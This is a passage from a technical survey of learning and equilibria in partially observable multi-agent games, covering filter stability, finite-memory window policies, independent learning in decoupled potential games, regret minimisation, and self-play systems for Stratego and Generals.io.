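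This condition can fail even if the observations are informative. Suppose the state never changes, and the observers assign probabilities 0.99 and 0.90 to "left". A "right" reading moves these to 0.96 and 0.69, so the gap triples. The beliefs still converge over many readings, and the game is observable with $\gamma=0.6$, but no positive $\rho$ satisfies the condition. Conversely, if the environment draws a new state at every step, old information is useless and $\rho=1$, even if the players' signals carry no information and $\gamma=0$.

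Noisy signals actually make filter stability easier to prove. McDonald and Yüksel show that the gap shrinks exponentially on average if

$$(1-d_T)(2-d_Q)<1 .$$

Here $d_T$ measures how much the distributions of the next state overlap for the two most different current states, and $d_Q$ does the same for signals. Both lie between 0 and 1. In the example, $d_T=0.48$ and $d_Q=0.4$, so the product $(1-d_T)(2-d_Q)$ is 0.83. Noisier signals raise $d_Q$ and lower the product, because a noisy signal can't push two beliefs far apart.

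*Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* argues that observability is a more reasonable assumption than mixing. A designer can often add or improve sensors, but usually can't change how the state moves. Mixing also has to hold under every policy, so a single action that freezes the state may break it.

### How long the window has to be

Kara and Yüksel (2020), in *Near Optimality of Finite Memory Feedback Policies*, study a single player who knows the rules and remembers only a window of recent history. Like Liu and Zhang, they fix the belief at the start of the window, which leaves finitely many beliefs to serve as the states of a problem with visible states. Yu and Bertsekas (2008) had shown that some finite window is good enough under certain conditions, but not how long it has to be. Kara and Yüksel prove that the loss shrinks exponentially as the window lengthens if the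 filter is exponentially stable.

If each step multiplies the error in the belief by 0.7, then 13 steps reduce it to $0.7^{13}\approx0.0097$, just under 1%. With two observations and two actions, each step adds one of four possible action–observation pairs to the record, so each player has $4^{13}$, or about 67 million, possible windows of 13 steps. Reducing the error by another factor of ten takes about 6.5 more steps, which multiplies the number of windows by about 7,700.

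If old information doesn't fade, there may be no useful window. For example, suppose a player learns at the start which of two doors hides a prize, then walks down a long corridor before choosing. Any window shorter than the corridor loses the only information the player needs. *Model-Based Learning of Near-Optimal Finite-Window Policies in POMDPs* (2026), Jordan and Kamgarpour's companion paper on single players, calls guarantees for finite windows seemingly hopeless without forgetting.

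### Games that never end

In Sang and Maheshwari's games, a reward $t$ steps from now counts only $\lambda^t$ times as much as a reward today, where $\lambda<1$, so total rewards stay finite. The players' records grow forever, and a prescription for a player's full private information would eventually have to cover infinitely many cases. Sang and Maheshwari therefore keep only the last $\ell$ additions to the common record and to each player's private record. In the resulting truncated game:

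- the state is the window on common information;
- each player's move is a prescription that gives an action for every possible private window;
- the rewards and transition probabilities come from a belief that starts from an arbitrary fixed guess before the window.

This game has finitely many states and moves, so it has an equilibrium in which the players' choices depend only on the current window. Players can use the same policies in the original game by ignoring everything older. The main theorem states that no player can then gain more than

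$$\epsilon(\ell)=\frac{2\bar r}{(1-\lambda)^2}\Big[4f(\ell)+4\lambda g(\ell)+\max_i f_i(\ell)\Big]$$

by deviating, even with unlimited memory. Here $\bar r$ is the largest possible reward in absolute value. The term $f(\ell)$ bounds the error in the common belief, and $f_i(\ell)$ the error in player $i$'s belief about the state and the other players' private windows. The term $g(\ell)$ bounds the effect that forgotten private information still has on what becomes public next. The theorem assumes that all three shrink to zero as the window grows.

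The proof bounds how much a player can gain in the original game by deviating from the truncated game's equilibrium. When everyone uses window policies, a player's values in the two games differ by at most some $\xi$. When all the others use window policies, unlimited memory gains a player at most some $\kappa$ over the best window policy. In the truncated game, a player can't gain by switching to another window policy. In the original game, the same switch gains at most $2\xi$, because the values before and after it can each differ by $\xi$ between the games. Unlimited memory adds at most $\kappa$, so the total gain is at most $2\xi+\kappa$.

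Sang and Maheshwari also assume, as Nayyar and colleagues do, that the common belief doesn't depend on the players' policies. This rules out games like poker. The rules that determine what becomes public or private must also be the same at every step.

The paper's example satisfies all the assumptions. Only one player, the leader, can affect the hidden global state. Everyone sees the leader's past actions and a noisy public signal of that state. Each other player also sees a private local state, which the environment redraws at every step with probabilities that depend only on the leader's last action. The belief errors shrink like $\alpha^\ell$, and $g$ is zero. If the global state has two values, the public signal is right 70% of the time, and the state switches with probability 0.35, then $\alpha=0.7$. With $\lambda=0.9$ and rewards between −1 and 1, a window of 26 steps guarantees that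 the gain stays below 0.1, when total rewards can range from −10 to 10.

The truncated game is finite but enormous. If each local state has two values, there are 67 million private windows of 26 steps, and a prescription must specify an action for each. Sang and Maheshwari prove how good the approximation is but leave algorithms for solving or learning the truncated game to future work. The example is also of little help in understanding the difficult case, because old local states are almost useless once the environment has redrawn them.

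### The cost of more players

The bounds of Liu and colleagues and of Liu and Zhang grow exponentially with the number of players, even with shorter records. Part of the difficulty comes from seeking a Nash equilibrium. According to *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency in Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), learning one in a general game takes exponentially many samples even when everyone sees the state. Learning correlated or coarse correlated equilibria doesn't take exponentially many samples, and neither does learning Nash equilibria in Markov potential games.

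Jordan and Kamgarpour assume decoupled dynamics in addition to a potential. Each player has their own hidden state, which only that player's actions affect, and observes signals about that state alone. The starting states are independent. Players affect each other only through their rewards, $r_i(s,\mathbf a)$, which can depend on everyone's states and actions.

With decoupled dynamics and fixed, independent policies, one player's observations contain no information about another's. In the sensor game, by contrast, a player who reads "left" has reason to think that the other player probably did too. Under decoupled dynamics, each player needs a belief only about their own state, and the others matter only through their average effect on rewards. If ten players each have 1,000 possible windows, there are $10^{30}$ combinations, but ten separate tables of 1,000 rows are enough.

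### Potential games

A game has a potential if a single function $\phi$ records what any player gains by a change of their own. At each step, if player $i$ changes from state $s_i$ and action $a_i$ to $s_i'$ and $a_i'$ while everything else stays the same, then

$$r_i(s_i',s_{-i},a_i',a_{-i})-r_i(s_i,s_{-i},a_i,a_{-i})=\phi(s_i',s_{-i},a_i',a_{-i})-\phi(s_i,s_{-i},a_i,a_{-i}).$$

Jordan and Kamgarpour's main example has two users who share a wireless channel. Each has a queue that is empty or holds a packet, and at each step can transmit or wait. A user gets 0.5 per step, plus 0.3 for transmitting a packet, minus 0.15 for transmitting at all and minus 0.35 if both transmit. If both queues hold a packet, the rewards are:

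| Who transmits | User 1's reward | User 2's reward | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Only user 1 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Only user 2 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| Both | 0.30 | 0.30 | −0.05 |

The users disagree about who should transmit, but whenever one of them changes their action, the potential changes by exactly as much as that user's reward. If they take turns improving their own rewards, the potential keeps rising, so they must stop at an equilibrium. Matching pennies has no potential because the players' improvements form a cycle.

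Decoupled dynamics extend this from one step to the whole game. The difference between user 1's reward and the potential depends only on user 2's queue and action. User 1 can't affect either, so this difference stays the same when user 1 changes policy. If user 1 could fill user 2's queue, the argument would fail. When all players have the same reward, that reward is itself a potential.

### The game over windows

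Jordan and Kamgarpour replace the original game with one whose state is the list of all players' windows. Rewards and transitions are averages over the beliefs that the windows imply. A window of $m$ steps contains $m$ observations and the $m-1$ actions between them, so under filter stability its belief is wrong by at most $(1-\rho)^{m-1}$. This changes the expected reward at one step by at most twice that amount. It also changes the probabilities of the next observations, which can affect later rewards up to $H$ times as much. Over $H$ steps, the error in a player's value is at most

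$$\epsilon_\rho^m=4H^2(1-\rho)^{m-1}.$$

An exact equilibrium of the window game is therefore a $2\epsilon_\rho^m$-equilibrium of the original, even against players who remember everything. This part of the analysis doesn't require decoupled dynamics. In a 100-step game with $\rho=0.3$, a 33-step window guarantees that no player can gain more than 1 out of a possible 100 by deviating. With two observations and two actions, a player has about $4\times10^{19}$ such windows, compared with $8\times10^{59}$ complete histories.

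The original game has an exact potential, but the window game has only an approximate one because its values can differ from the true values by up to $\epsilon_\rho^m$. A player's gain from changing policy can therefore differ from the change in potential by up to $2\epsilon_\rho^m$. The window must be long enough that these errors don't cancel the players' improvements.

### Learning independently

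All players agree beforehand to use the same algorithm, but they exchange no information while it runs. In each round, every player does the following:

1. Play a batch of episodes with the current policy, but choose a random action with a small probability $\zeta$ at each step.
2. For every window and action, count which windows followed and average the rewards received.
3. Work backwards from the last step to estimate the value of each action after each window, assuming that everyone keeps their current policy.
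4. Reduce all action probabilities by a share $\eta$ and give this probability to the action with the highest estimated value. Use a smaller $\eta$ in later rounds.

The small steps prevent the players from overreacting to each other. When both users in the table wait, each would do better by transmitting, but if both switch completely, they interfere and want to switch back. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues introduced this gradual method in *Markov Games with Decoupled Dynamics* (2023) for players who can see their own states. Jordan and Kamgarpour apply it to windows of recent history.

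The averages in step 2 let players learn from rewards that depend on hidden states. Suppose a user's first reading indicates a packet, which is correct with probability 0.55, and the other user transmits 40% of the time. The average reward for transmitting is

$$0.5+0.3\cdot0.55-0.15-0.35\cdot0.4=0.375 .$$

The user finds this number by averaging rewards of 0.65, 0.35, 0.30 and 0, without knowing the accuracy of the reading, the other user's policy or the formula. The average is slightly biased because the others sometimes explore at random and windows leave out older information. Jordan and Kamgarpour show that this bias grows only polynomially with the number of players.

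The equilibrium guarantee covers only deviations that ignore rewards during play, as the learned policies do. This matters in the transmission game, where the four possible rewards for transmitting are all different. A user who could act on its reward would know whether the queue had held a packet and whether the other user had transmitted.

Independent learning doesn't guarantee a good equilibrium either. When both queues hold a packet and only the current step counts, both users transmitting with probability $3/7$ is an equilibrium. Each then has an expected reward of 0.5, no more than if neither transmitted. Their combined reward is 1.0, compared with 1.15 if only one transmits. Zhang and colleagues give a condition on the rewards at each step that limits how bad the worst equilibrium of the whole game can be. Without this condition, losses can build up across steps. Zhang and colleagues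 construct a three-step game whose worst equilibrium achieves only $7/16$ of the best possible total, even though the worst equilibrium for each step's rewards taken alone achieves at least $1/2$ of the best total for that step.

### What the theorem guarantees

With high probability, at least one round's policies form an $\epsilon$-equilibrium. Apart from a factor for the probability of failure, the number of episodes and the computing time are at most

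$$\left(\frac{\kappa NHAO}{\beta\epsilon}\right)^{C\rho^{-1}\log(A/(\beta\epsilon))},$$

where $N$ is the number of players and $C$ is a constant. $A$ and $O$ are now the largest numbers of actions and observations of any single player, so ten players with three actions each have $A=3$ instead of 59,049. The number of players doesn't appear in the exponent. With the other quantities fixed, the cost is therefore polynomial in $N$. The theorem doesn't identify the successful round, however, and players who share nothing have no obvious way to agree on it.

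The constant $\beta$ is the smallest probability of any observation in any state. It must be positive so that players see every window often enough to learn about it. Jordan and Kamgarpour suggest that players can make $\beta$ positive by adding random noise to their observations. But noise makes the observations less useful, so the players would learn an equilibrium of a game with worse sensors.

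The most demanding assumption is concentrability, measured by the constant $\kappa$. It concerns the ratio between how often a player's best reply would reach each window and how often the player's updated policy does. If the best reply reaches some window in half of all episodes and the updated policy reaches it in one of every 1,000, the ratio is 500. The theorem requires a suitable average of the largest ratios to stay below $\kappa$ over all rounds. Zhang and colleagues instead assume that every policy visits every state with at least some fixed probability. That assumption would be useless for windows, because there are 67 million of them and some must have a probability of at most one in 67 million. Concentrability avoids that problem, but it depends on what the algorithm does during its run, so nobody can check it from the game's rules alone. Researchers do not yet know which games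 have a small $\kappa$.

### Two simulations

Jordan and Kamgarpour tested the transmission game over six steps. An empty queue receives a packet with probability 0.125. A packet leaves the queue with probability 0.8 if the user transmits and 0.06 if the user waits. They ran 500 rounds of 100,000 episodes and repeated the experiment eight times for each window length from one to six. They also calculated exactly how much a player with full memory could gain by deviating.

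For every window length, this gain fell by a factor of roughly ten to a hundred within about 20 rounds and then levelled off. Longer windows led to smaller final gains, except that windows of five and six steps gave the same result.

The theory doesn't explain why short windows did so well. In this game $\rho$ is only about 0.004, because packets stay in the queue for a long time. For a five-step window, the bound $\epsilon_\rho^m$ is about 142, although a player's total reward can't exceed 6. The required number of episodes is also unrealistic. With $\epsilon=0.1$ and a six-step window, one factor in the theorem's batch size is about $6\times10^{19}$.

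In the second simulation, two robots cross a 3-by-3 grid with two walls and a narrow passage in the centre. They have ten steps to reach the same goal. Each robot gets 10 on arrival, loses 1 for every step before that, and loses 5 instead of 1 when both are in the same cell. A robot's sensor shows its true cell half the time and a random cell otherwise. A random action replaces one move in ten.

| Window | Combined reward after 100 rounds |
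|---|---|
| 1 step | about −19 |
| 2 steps | about 5.15 |
| 3 steps | about 5.32 |

Robots that remembered only their latest reading didn't learn to reach the goal, but those with one more step of memory did. Filter stability fails in this experiment because a robot that is certain it has reached the goal stays certain, whatever its sensor shows. The experiment also doesn't show that the robots found an equilibrium. Jordan and Kamgarpour report only the rewards because an exact test would have to consider about $2.8\times10^{15}$ histories.

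### How common are decoupled dynamics?

Jordan and Kamgarpour list wireless networks, local energy markets and groups of robots as applications. In each, decoupling is an approximation that leaves out some of the ways players affect each other.

- **Wireless networks.** Each user's queue depends on that user's own transmissions and on new packets. But real interference can stop a packet from getting through, which leaves it in the queue. The simulation avoids this by giving a transmission the same chance of success whether or not the other user transmits, and charging for interference through the reward.
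- **Energy markets.** A household's battery level depends on its own generation, use and charging, while prices depend on everyone. Jordan and Kamgarpour assume that the households are far apart and have independent local conditions. Solar panels on the same street would violate this, because the same cloud covers all of them.
- **Robots.** Each robot moves according to its own controls, and the reward penalises collisions. In the simulation two robots can occupy one cell, whereas real robots would block or damage each other.

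The approximation is most plausible when such effects are rare or weak. It doesn't fit games in which the players are uncertain about the same thing, such as the rescuers looking for one victim or poker players drawing from one deck. Zhang and colleagues also point out that each player's policy is limited to local information, whereas a real vehicle can often detect the cars around it and would benefit from reacting to them.

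## How are neural networks trained to play such games?

Poker doesn't have decoupled dynamics, but its states form a tree and its players never forget what they have seen or done. Stratego, a board game in which each player hides the ranks of their pieces from the opponent, has the same structure. Learning methods with strong guarantees exist for such games, and the neural networks that now beat the best human players use some of the same ideas.

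### Information sets and regret

An information set is a group of states that a player can't tell apart. In the small poker game from earlier, player 2 has one information set, "player 1 has bet", which contains one state for each card player 1 could hold. Player 1 has two information sets, one for each card. With perfect recall, each information set corresponds to a single history of the player's own observations and actions, so a policy is a table with one row per information set.

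Kozuno, Munos and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Free Learning for Two-Player Zero-Sum Partially Observable Markov Games*, treat these games as POMGs. Because of the tree, the probability that play reaches state $s$ and the players then choose actions $a$ and $b$ is a product of three factors,

$$p(s)\cdot\mu(x,a)\cdot\nu(y,b),$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the players' information sets. The first factor comes from chance, the second from all of player 1's choices so far, and the third from all of player 2's. If player 2's policy is fixed, player 1's expected reward is therefore linear in $\mu$, and standard methods for keeping regret low in linear problems apply. Regret here means the shortfall against the best fixed policy in hindsight.

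Counterfactual regret minimisation, which Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007, does this separately at every information set. It can use regret matching, which chooses each action with probability proportional to how much more the player would have earned by always taking it. Suppose that in the small poker game, player 1 always bets on a high card and bluffs half the time on a low one, and player 2 calls half the time. Bluffing earns −0.5 on average and folding earns −1, so player 1 regrets not bluffing more and bluffs every time in the next round. Player 2 similarly switches to always calling, which makes every bluff lose 2. Over the two rounds, the total regret is 0.25 for bluffing and 0.75 for folding, so player 1 bluffs a quarter of the time in the third round.

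The policies keep fluctuating, but their averages approach the equilibrium, in which player 1 bluffs with probability 1/3 and player 2 calls with probability 2/3. In general, if the two players' regrets over $T$ rounds add up to $R$, the amounts they could gain by deviating from the average policies add up to at most $R/T$. At each information set, the average must give more weight to rounds in which the player's own choices made reaching that set more likely. For example, if a player reached a decision with probability 0.9 in one round and always bet there, and reached it with probability 0.1 in another and always folded, the average policy is to bet there 90% of the time.

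### How many games a table needs

A learner that doesn't know the rules can't calculate these regrets exactly. Kozuno and colleagues estimate losses from sampled games, using only each player's own observations, actions and rewards. If a player takes an action with probability 0.01 and loses 1, dividing the loss by the probability gives an estimate of 100. This is correct on average, because the estimate is 0 whenever the player doesn't take the action, but it is very noisy. Adding a small constant such as 0.01 to the divisor halves the estimate to 50. The learner then underestimates the losses from rare actions, so it tries them more often.

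Suppose the players have $X$ and $Y$ information sets and $A$ and $B$ actions. Apart from logarithms and factors for the horizon, this method finds an $\epsilon$-equilibrium in about $(X^2A+Y^2B)/\epsilon^2$ episodes. Bai, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Near-Optimal Learning of Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Information*, reduce this to

$$\frac{XA+YB}{\epsilon^2}$$

and prove that no algorithm can do better in general. If each player has 1,000 information sets and two actions, and $\epsilon=0.1$, the number of episodes falls from 400 million to 400,000.

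The improvement comes from balanced exploration. Suppose one door leads to a single room, and another leads to a hall with 99 more doors, each leading to one room. A player who chooses doors uniformly at random enters the single room half the time and each of the others about 0.5% of the time. A balanced player chooses the hall 99% of the time, so they enter every room equally often. Balancing requires knowledge of the tree's shape, which Kozuno and colleagues' method doesn't require. Bai and colleagues also show that in games with any number of players, if everyone uses the algorithm, the players' average play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium.

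These regret bounds hold against any opponent, even though the learner never sees the opponent's observations. They don't contradict the lower bound from the burglary game, because a burglar with 20 floors to climb has more than a million information sets. The number of information sets usually grows exponentially with the length of the game, so even the best possible table soon becomes too large.

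### From tables to networks

A neural network replaces the table with a function that takes a description of the player's situation and returns a probability for each action. Similar situations produce similar outputs, so the network can choose sensible actions in situations that did not come up in training. The training program has the network play against itself instead of calculating regrets. It raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and lowers the probability of those that turned out worse. This is a policy-gradient method. The most widely used version, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), limits how much each update can change the policy.

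The network can take in the whole history through a recurrent memory or attention to past steps, but the strongest systems mostly rely on recent history and hand-chosen summaries. The network in the 2025 Stratego system receives the last 32 moves and 455 board-sized grids of numbers, which record facts such as where each piece started and which pieces it has threatened or fled from. The researchers found that a memory that learns across time greatly improved predictions of hidden pieces but made self-play training too slow to be worthwhile. A hand-chosen summary may discard information a player needs, so the perfect recall that the tree-game theorems assume no longer strictly holds.

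### Why self-play can cycle

In matching pennies, one player wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. If the second player shows heads slightly too often, the first shifts towards heads. The second then shifts towards tails, the first follows, and so on. Regret methods deal with this cycling by averaging over all past policies, but neural networks are hard to average. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, note that plain self-play can end with policies that an opponent can exploit to the maximum.

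Adding a pull towards a fixed reference policy $\rho$ can stop the cycling. Magnetic mirror descent (MMD), introduced in 2023, updates a policy by

$$\pi_{t+1}=\arg\max_{\pi}\Big[\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi}\,q(a)-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho)-\tfrac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_t)\Big],$$

where $q(a)$ is the estimated value of action $a$ and KL measures how much two distributions differ. The first term favours profitable actions, the second keeps the policy near $\rho$, and the third keeps it near the previous policy. If $\rho$ chooses uniformly at random, the second term works much like the "entropy bonus" for random play that many policy-gradient methods already include.

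Suppose both players in matching pennies use this rule with a stake of 1 and $\eta=0.1$, starting close to 50:50. Without the pull, their distance from 50:50 grows by about 0.5% per step and is 2.7 times as large after 200 steps. With $\alpha=0.2$ and a uniform $\rho$, the distance shrinks by about 1.5% per step and is a twentieth of its original size after 200 steps.

The pull also moves the point where the policies settle. In the penalty kick where half the shots to the right go in even against a goalkeeper who dives right, the kicker should shoot right with probability 2/3 (about 66.7%), and the goalkeeper should dive right with the same probability. With $\alpha=0.2$, the kicker settles at about 70% and the goalkeeper at about 56%. With $\alpha=0.02$, they settle at about 67.5% and 65.7%. A training program can therefore start with a strong pull and weaken it over time.

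In *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) move the reference policy instead. They let the policies settle, make the result the new reference, and repeat. In their matching-pennies example, the reference starts at 99.9% heads for both players, and the policies first settle at 90% heads for one player and 26% for the other. With exact updates, the sequence of reference policies provably converges to a Nash equilibrium of the original game.

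### Measuring exploitability

To find out how close a trained network is to equilibrium, one has to know how much a perfect opponent would gain. For a two-player zero-sum game in which player 1 earns $J$, Rudolph and colleagues define exploitability as

$$\frac{\max_{\pi_1'}J(\pi_1',\pi_2)-\min_{\pi_2'}J(\pi_1,\pi_2')}{2}.$$

In the ordinary penalty kick, where a goalkeeper who dives to the correct side always saves, suppose both players choose right with probability 2/3. A kicker who always shoots left scores against this goalkeeper with probability 2/3, and a goalkeeper who always dives right reduces this kicker's chance of scoring to 1/3. The exploitability is half the difference, or 1/6.

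Winning against a few opponents isn't a good substitute for measuring exploitability, because policy A may beat B and B may beat C, while C beats A. Exact exploitability used to be available mainly for very small games, but Rudolph and colleagues wrote programs that compute it in under two minutes for five larger ones. Players in the dark and phantom games don't see each other's moves. A player who tries to move to an occupied cell chooses again in the standard version and loses a turn in the "abrupt" version.

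| Game | States | Information sets | Value for the first player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's dice, two five-sided dice each | 236 million | 15.7 million | 0.02 |
| Dark hex, 3 by 3 | 19.1 billion | 6.1 million | 1.00 |
| Abrupt dark hex, 3 by 3 | 29.3 billion | 27.3 million | 0.38 |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 19.9 billion | 6.0 million | 0.67 |
| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 27.1 billion | 23.3 million | 0.55 |

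They compared seven methods. PPO, its variant PPG, and MMD are general policy-gradient methods. NFSP trains a best reply to the average of past policies, and PSRO trains one to an equilibrium among past policies. ESCHER is a neural form of counterfactual regret minimisation, and R-NaD is the method of Perolat and colleagues. For each game and method, they tried 50 settings with three random seeds each, then ran the best five again with ten new seeds each. In total, they did 7,000 runs of 10 million steps each.

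The three general policy-gradient methods did best and were about equally good. NFSP and R-NaD matched them in a few cases but usually had higher exploitability. PSRO did well only occasionally, in dark hex, and ESCHER was never competitive. Matches between the trained policies gave a similar ranking.

Four of the five games are similar, and newer variants of NFSP and PSRO might do better. Preliminary tests suggested that all the methods would keep improving after 10 million steps, so longer training could change the ranking. Two of the co-authors helped invent MMD, and the group expected this outcome. They published all their settings and results so that others could check for bias. The experiment is good evidence that well-tuned general methods are hard to beat on games of this size, but it doesn't show that they converge to an equilibrium.

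### Stratego

Stratego is far too large for such a measurement. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than $10^{33}$ ways, and Perolat and colleagues note that even estimating a best reply during training is intractable. Their system, DeepNash, won 42 of 50 ranked games on the website Gravon in 2022 and reached third place. However, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) write in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that most of the strongest players had left the site. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, including one to Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion.

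Sokota and colleagues' system, Ataraxos, beat Niemeijer in a 20-game series with 15 wins, 1 loss and 4 draws. He had three weeks to look for weaknesses, and knew that the system would not adapt to him. The system has four main parts:

1. One network arranges the pieces and another moves them. Both learn from self-play.
2. Training starts with strong regularisation and large updates, and reduces both together. The reference policy for moves picks a random piece and then a random legal move for it. Weakening the regularisation too fast made the policies predictable, left them unable to improve further, and often made them easy to exploit.
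3. A third network learns to guess the opponent's hidden pieces. The training program knows the true pieces in self-play games, so it can correct every guess.
4. Before each move, the system samples possible arrangements of the hidden pieces, plays each candidate move forward for up to 40 moves, and uses the results for one more regularised update of its policy.

The search raised the system's Elo rating from 2095 to 2218. Without the term that keeps the new policy close to the trained one, the rating fell to 1733, because the search exploited quirks of the network that other opponents don't share. Replacing the learned guesses about hidden pieces with guesses based on random play lowered the full system's rating to 2148, so the learned guesses accounted for a little over half of the gain from searching.

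Training took 163 million games, compared with about 5.5 billion for DeepNash, and cost less than $8,000, compared with an estimated $3 million to $4.5 million. The same approach also set records in Hanabi, a cooperative card game, averaging 24.65 out of 25 points with two players.

A series of games against one person gives only a lower bound on exploitability. Niemeijer scored 15%, counting draws as half a win, so the best possible opponent would score at least about that much, but nobody knows how much more.

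### Self-play in a faster game

Even simpler training worked in Generals.io, an online strategy game in which two armies search for each other's base under a fog that hides most of the map. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, used PPO to train a network against its current self. The reward depended only on winning or losing, and the only regularisation towards random play was an entropy bonus. Training began with the two bases close together to make early wins possible.

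After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the system won 946 of 1,147 rated games over two months. It also beat the two strongest human players, 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18.

The system plays with a running average of the network's parameters over roughly the last thousand updates. After the early stage of training, this version was on average 65 Elo points stronger than the latest network. Regret methods need a similar averaging step, but the theorem about regret doesn't explain this improvement, because averaging the parameters of two networks isn't the same as averaging their policies.

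One component of the network also seems to track a belief about where the enemy base is. After the armies met but before the base was visible, the three-by-three-cell patch of the map that received the most attention from this component was within one patch of the base 79% of the time, compared with 12% for random guesses. The network wasn't trained to predict the base's location, and Straka and colleagues haven't shown that its moves depend on this component.

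### Critics that see the hidden state

Many training programs pair the policy network, called the actor, with a second network, the critic, which estimates how much reward will follow. Players don't need the critic after training, so it can use information they will never have, such as the hidden state. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Baisero and colleagues, 2024) shows that this common practice can push policies in the wrong direction in teams with a shared reward.

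Suppose a prize is equally likely to be behind the left or the right door. A player first either looks, which reveals the correct door but subtracts 0.1 from its reward, or waits, which has no effect. The player then opens a door and receives 1 if it is correct. The expected total reward is 0.9 for looking and 0.5 for waiting. Suppose also that the player looks half the time and the critic's only input is the prize's location. When the player is about to open a door, the critic's estimate is 0.75, the average of 1 after looking and 0.5 after waiting. Critics commonly learn by adding the reward for one step to their own estimate for the next state. This critic's estimate is therefore $0.75-0.1=0.65$ for looking and 0.75 for waiting, so training makes the player less likely to look.

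The problem disappears if the critic sees both the state $s$ and the players' joint history $h$. The correct value of a joint action $a$ after history $h$ is

$$Q(h,a)=\sum_s\Pr(s\mid h)\,Q(h,s,a),$$

and replacing $Q(h,s,a)$ with $Q(s,a)$ discards what the players remember. According to *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024), critics that use both often perform best in practice. Lyu and colleagues found that critics that see only the state do little harm in many popular test problems, because those problems hide very little from the players.

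Giving the critic the whole team's histories and actions doesn't introduce bias, but it doesn't improve coordination either. Lyu and colleagues prove that a perfectly trained critic of this kind changes policies in the same direction on average as one given only a single player's history, and with at least as much noise. In their example, one player chooses cereal or pickles and the other chooses milk or vodka. Cereal is worth 3 with milk and 0 with vodka. If the second player chooses at random, a critic given only the first player's choice always values cereal at 1.5, while one given both choices values it at 3 or 0, depending on the drink. The critic given both choices may still be easier to train in practice, because it doesn't have to learn how the teammate behaves.

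### What extra information in training can guarantee

*Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studies two ways to use hidden states during training. The first, expert distillation, trains an expert that sees the state, then teaches a student to imitate it from observations alone. This can fail even with unlimited data. Suppose a player in the sensor game, whose readings are correct 80% of the time, can place a bet that pays 1 in the left state and loses 10 in the right one. The expert bets only in the left state, so the student sees it bet after 80% of "left" readings and 20% of "right" ones. A student that copies these frequencies loses 1.26 on average, but it would lose nothing by never betting.

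Distillation does work under Cai and colleagues' deterministic filter condition. The first observation must reveal the starting state. After that, the previous state, the action and the new observation must together determine the next state. The student can then keep track of the state without seeing it. The hidden combination lock satisfies this condition because it always starts in the good state and each action has a fixed result. An expert that sees the state can work out the combination one dial at a time, and the student then only has to repeat it. The number of episodes and the computing time both fall from exponential to polynomial.

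The second approach is an actor with a critic that sees both the state and the history. In its usual form, the amount of computation is proportional to the number of episodes played. Planning in observable POMDPs takes more than polynomial time under standard assumptions, so this method also needs more than polynomially many episodes. Cai and colleagues separate the two by updating the policy for every possible window $z$ of recent history at once:

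$$\pi^{t}(a\mid z)\;\propto\;\pi^{t-1}(a\mid z)\,\exp\Big(\eta\sum_s b(s\mid z)\,Q^{t-1}(z,s,a)\Big).$$

Here $b$ is an approximate belief learned from the states seen in training. After a "left" reading in the betting example, the sum is $0.8\cdot1-0.2\cdot10=-1.2$, so the player learns not to bet. In observable problems, this takes polynomially many episodes and quasi-polynomial time.

Cai and colleagues extend both results to games with several players. As in Liu and Zhang's work, the players must share enough information that their common beliefs don't depend on past policies. Liu and Zhang's method needs quasi-polynomially many episodes, so in observable games, seeing the states during training reduces the data needed but not the computing time. The guarantees apply to tabular methods, not neural networks.

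### Which theorems apply to these systems

Stratego, Generals.io and the five test games are all finite two-player zero-sum games, so each has an equilibrium and a single value. No theorem guarantees that the trained networks come close to an equilibrium.

| Result | What it covers | Why it doesn't cover these networks |
|---|---|---|
| Kozuno and colleagues; Bai and colleagues | Two-player zero-sum tree games with perfect recall | The methods keep a separate row for every information set |
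| Perolat and colleagues | Regularised learning in small zero-sum games | The proof needs exact updates that run until the policies settle |
| Liu and colleagues | Weakly revealing games | The algorithm is different, and its bound grows with the number of states |
| Qiu and colleagues | Zero-sum games in which players share one history | Stratego and Generals.io players keep secrets |
| Liu and Zhang; Cai and colleagues | Observable games with enough shared information | What a move reveals depends on the opponent's policy |
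| Lyu and colleagues | Teams with fully trained critics | It compares average updates and doesn't bound the distance from equilibrium |

A Stratego player has more than $10^{33}$ information sets at the first move alone, one for each arrangement of the player's own pieces. The lower bound of Bai and colleagues implies that, in the worst game of that size, any algorithm needs at least about $10^{33}$ episodes to find a good approximate equilibrium. Ataraxos learned to beat the world's best player from 163 million episodes. Stratego must therefore be far easier to play well than the worst case, presumably because what a network learns in one position helps in many similar ones. The general theory of model classes bounds this kind of reduction in episodes through realizability and the GEC, but nobody has calculated such a bound for Stratego.
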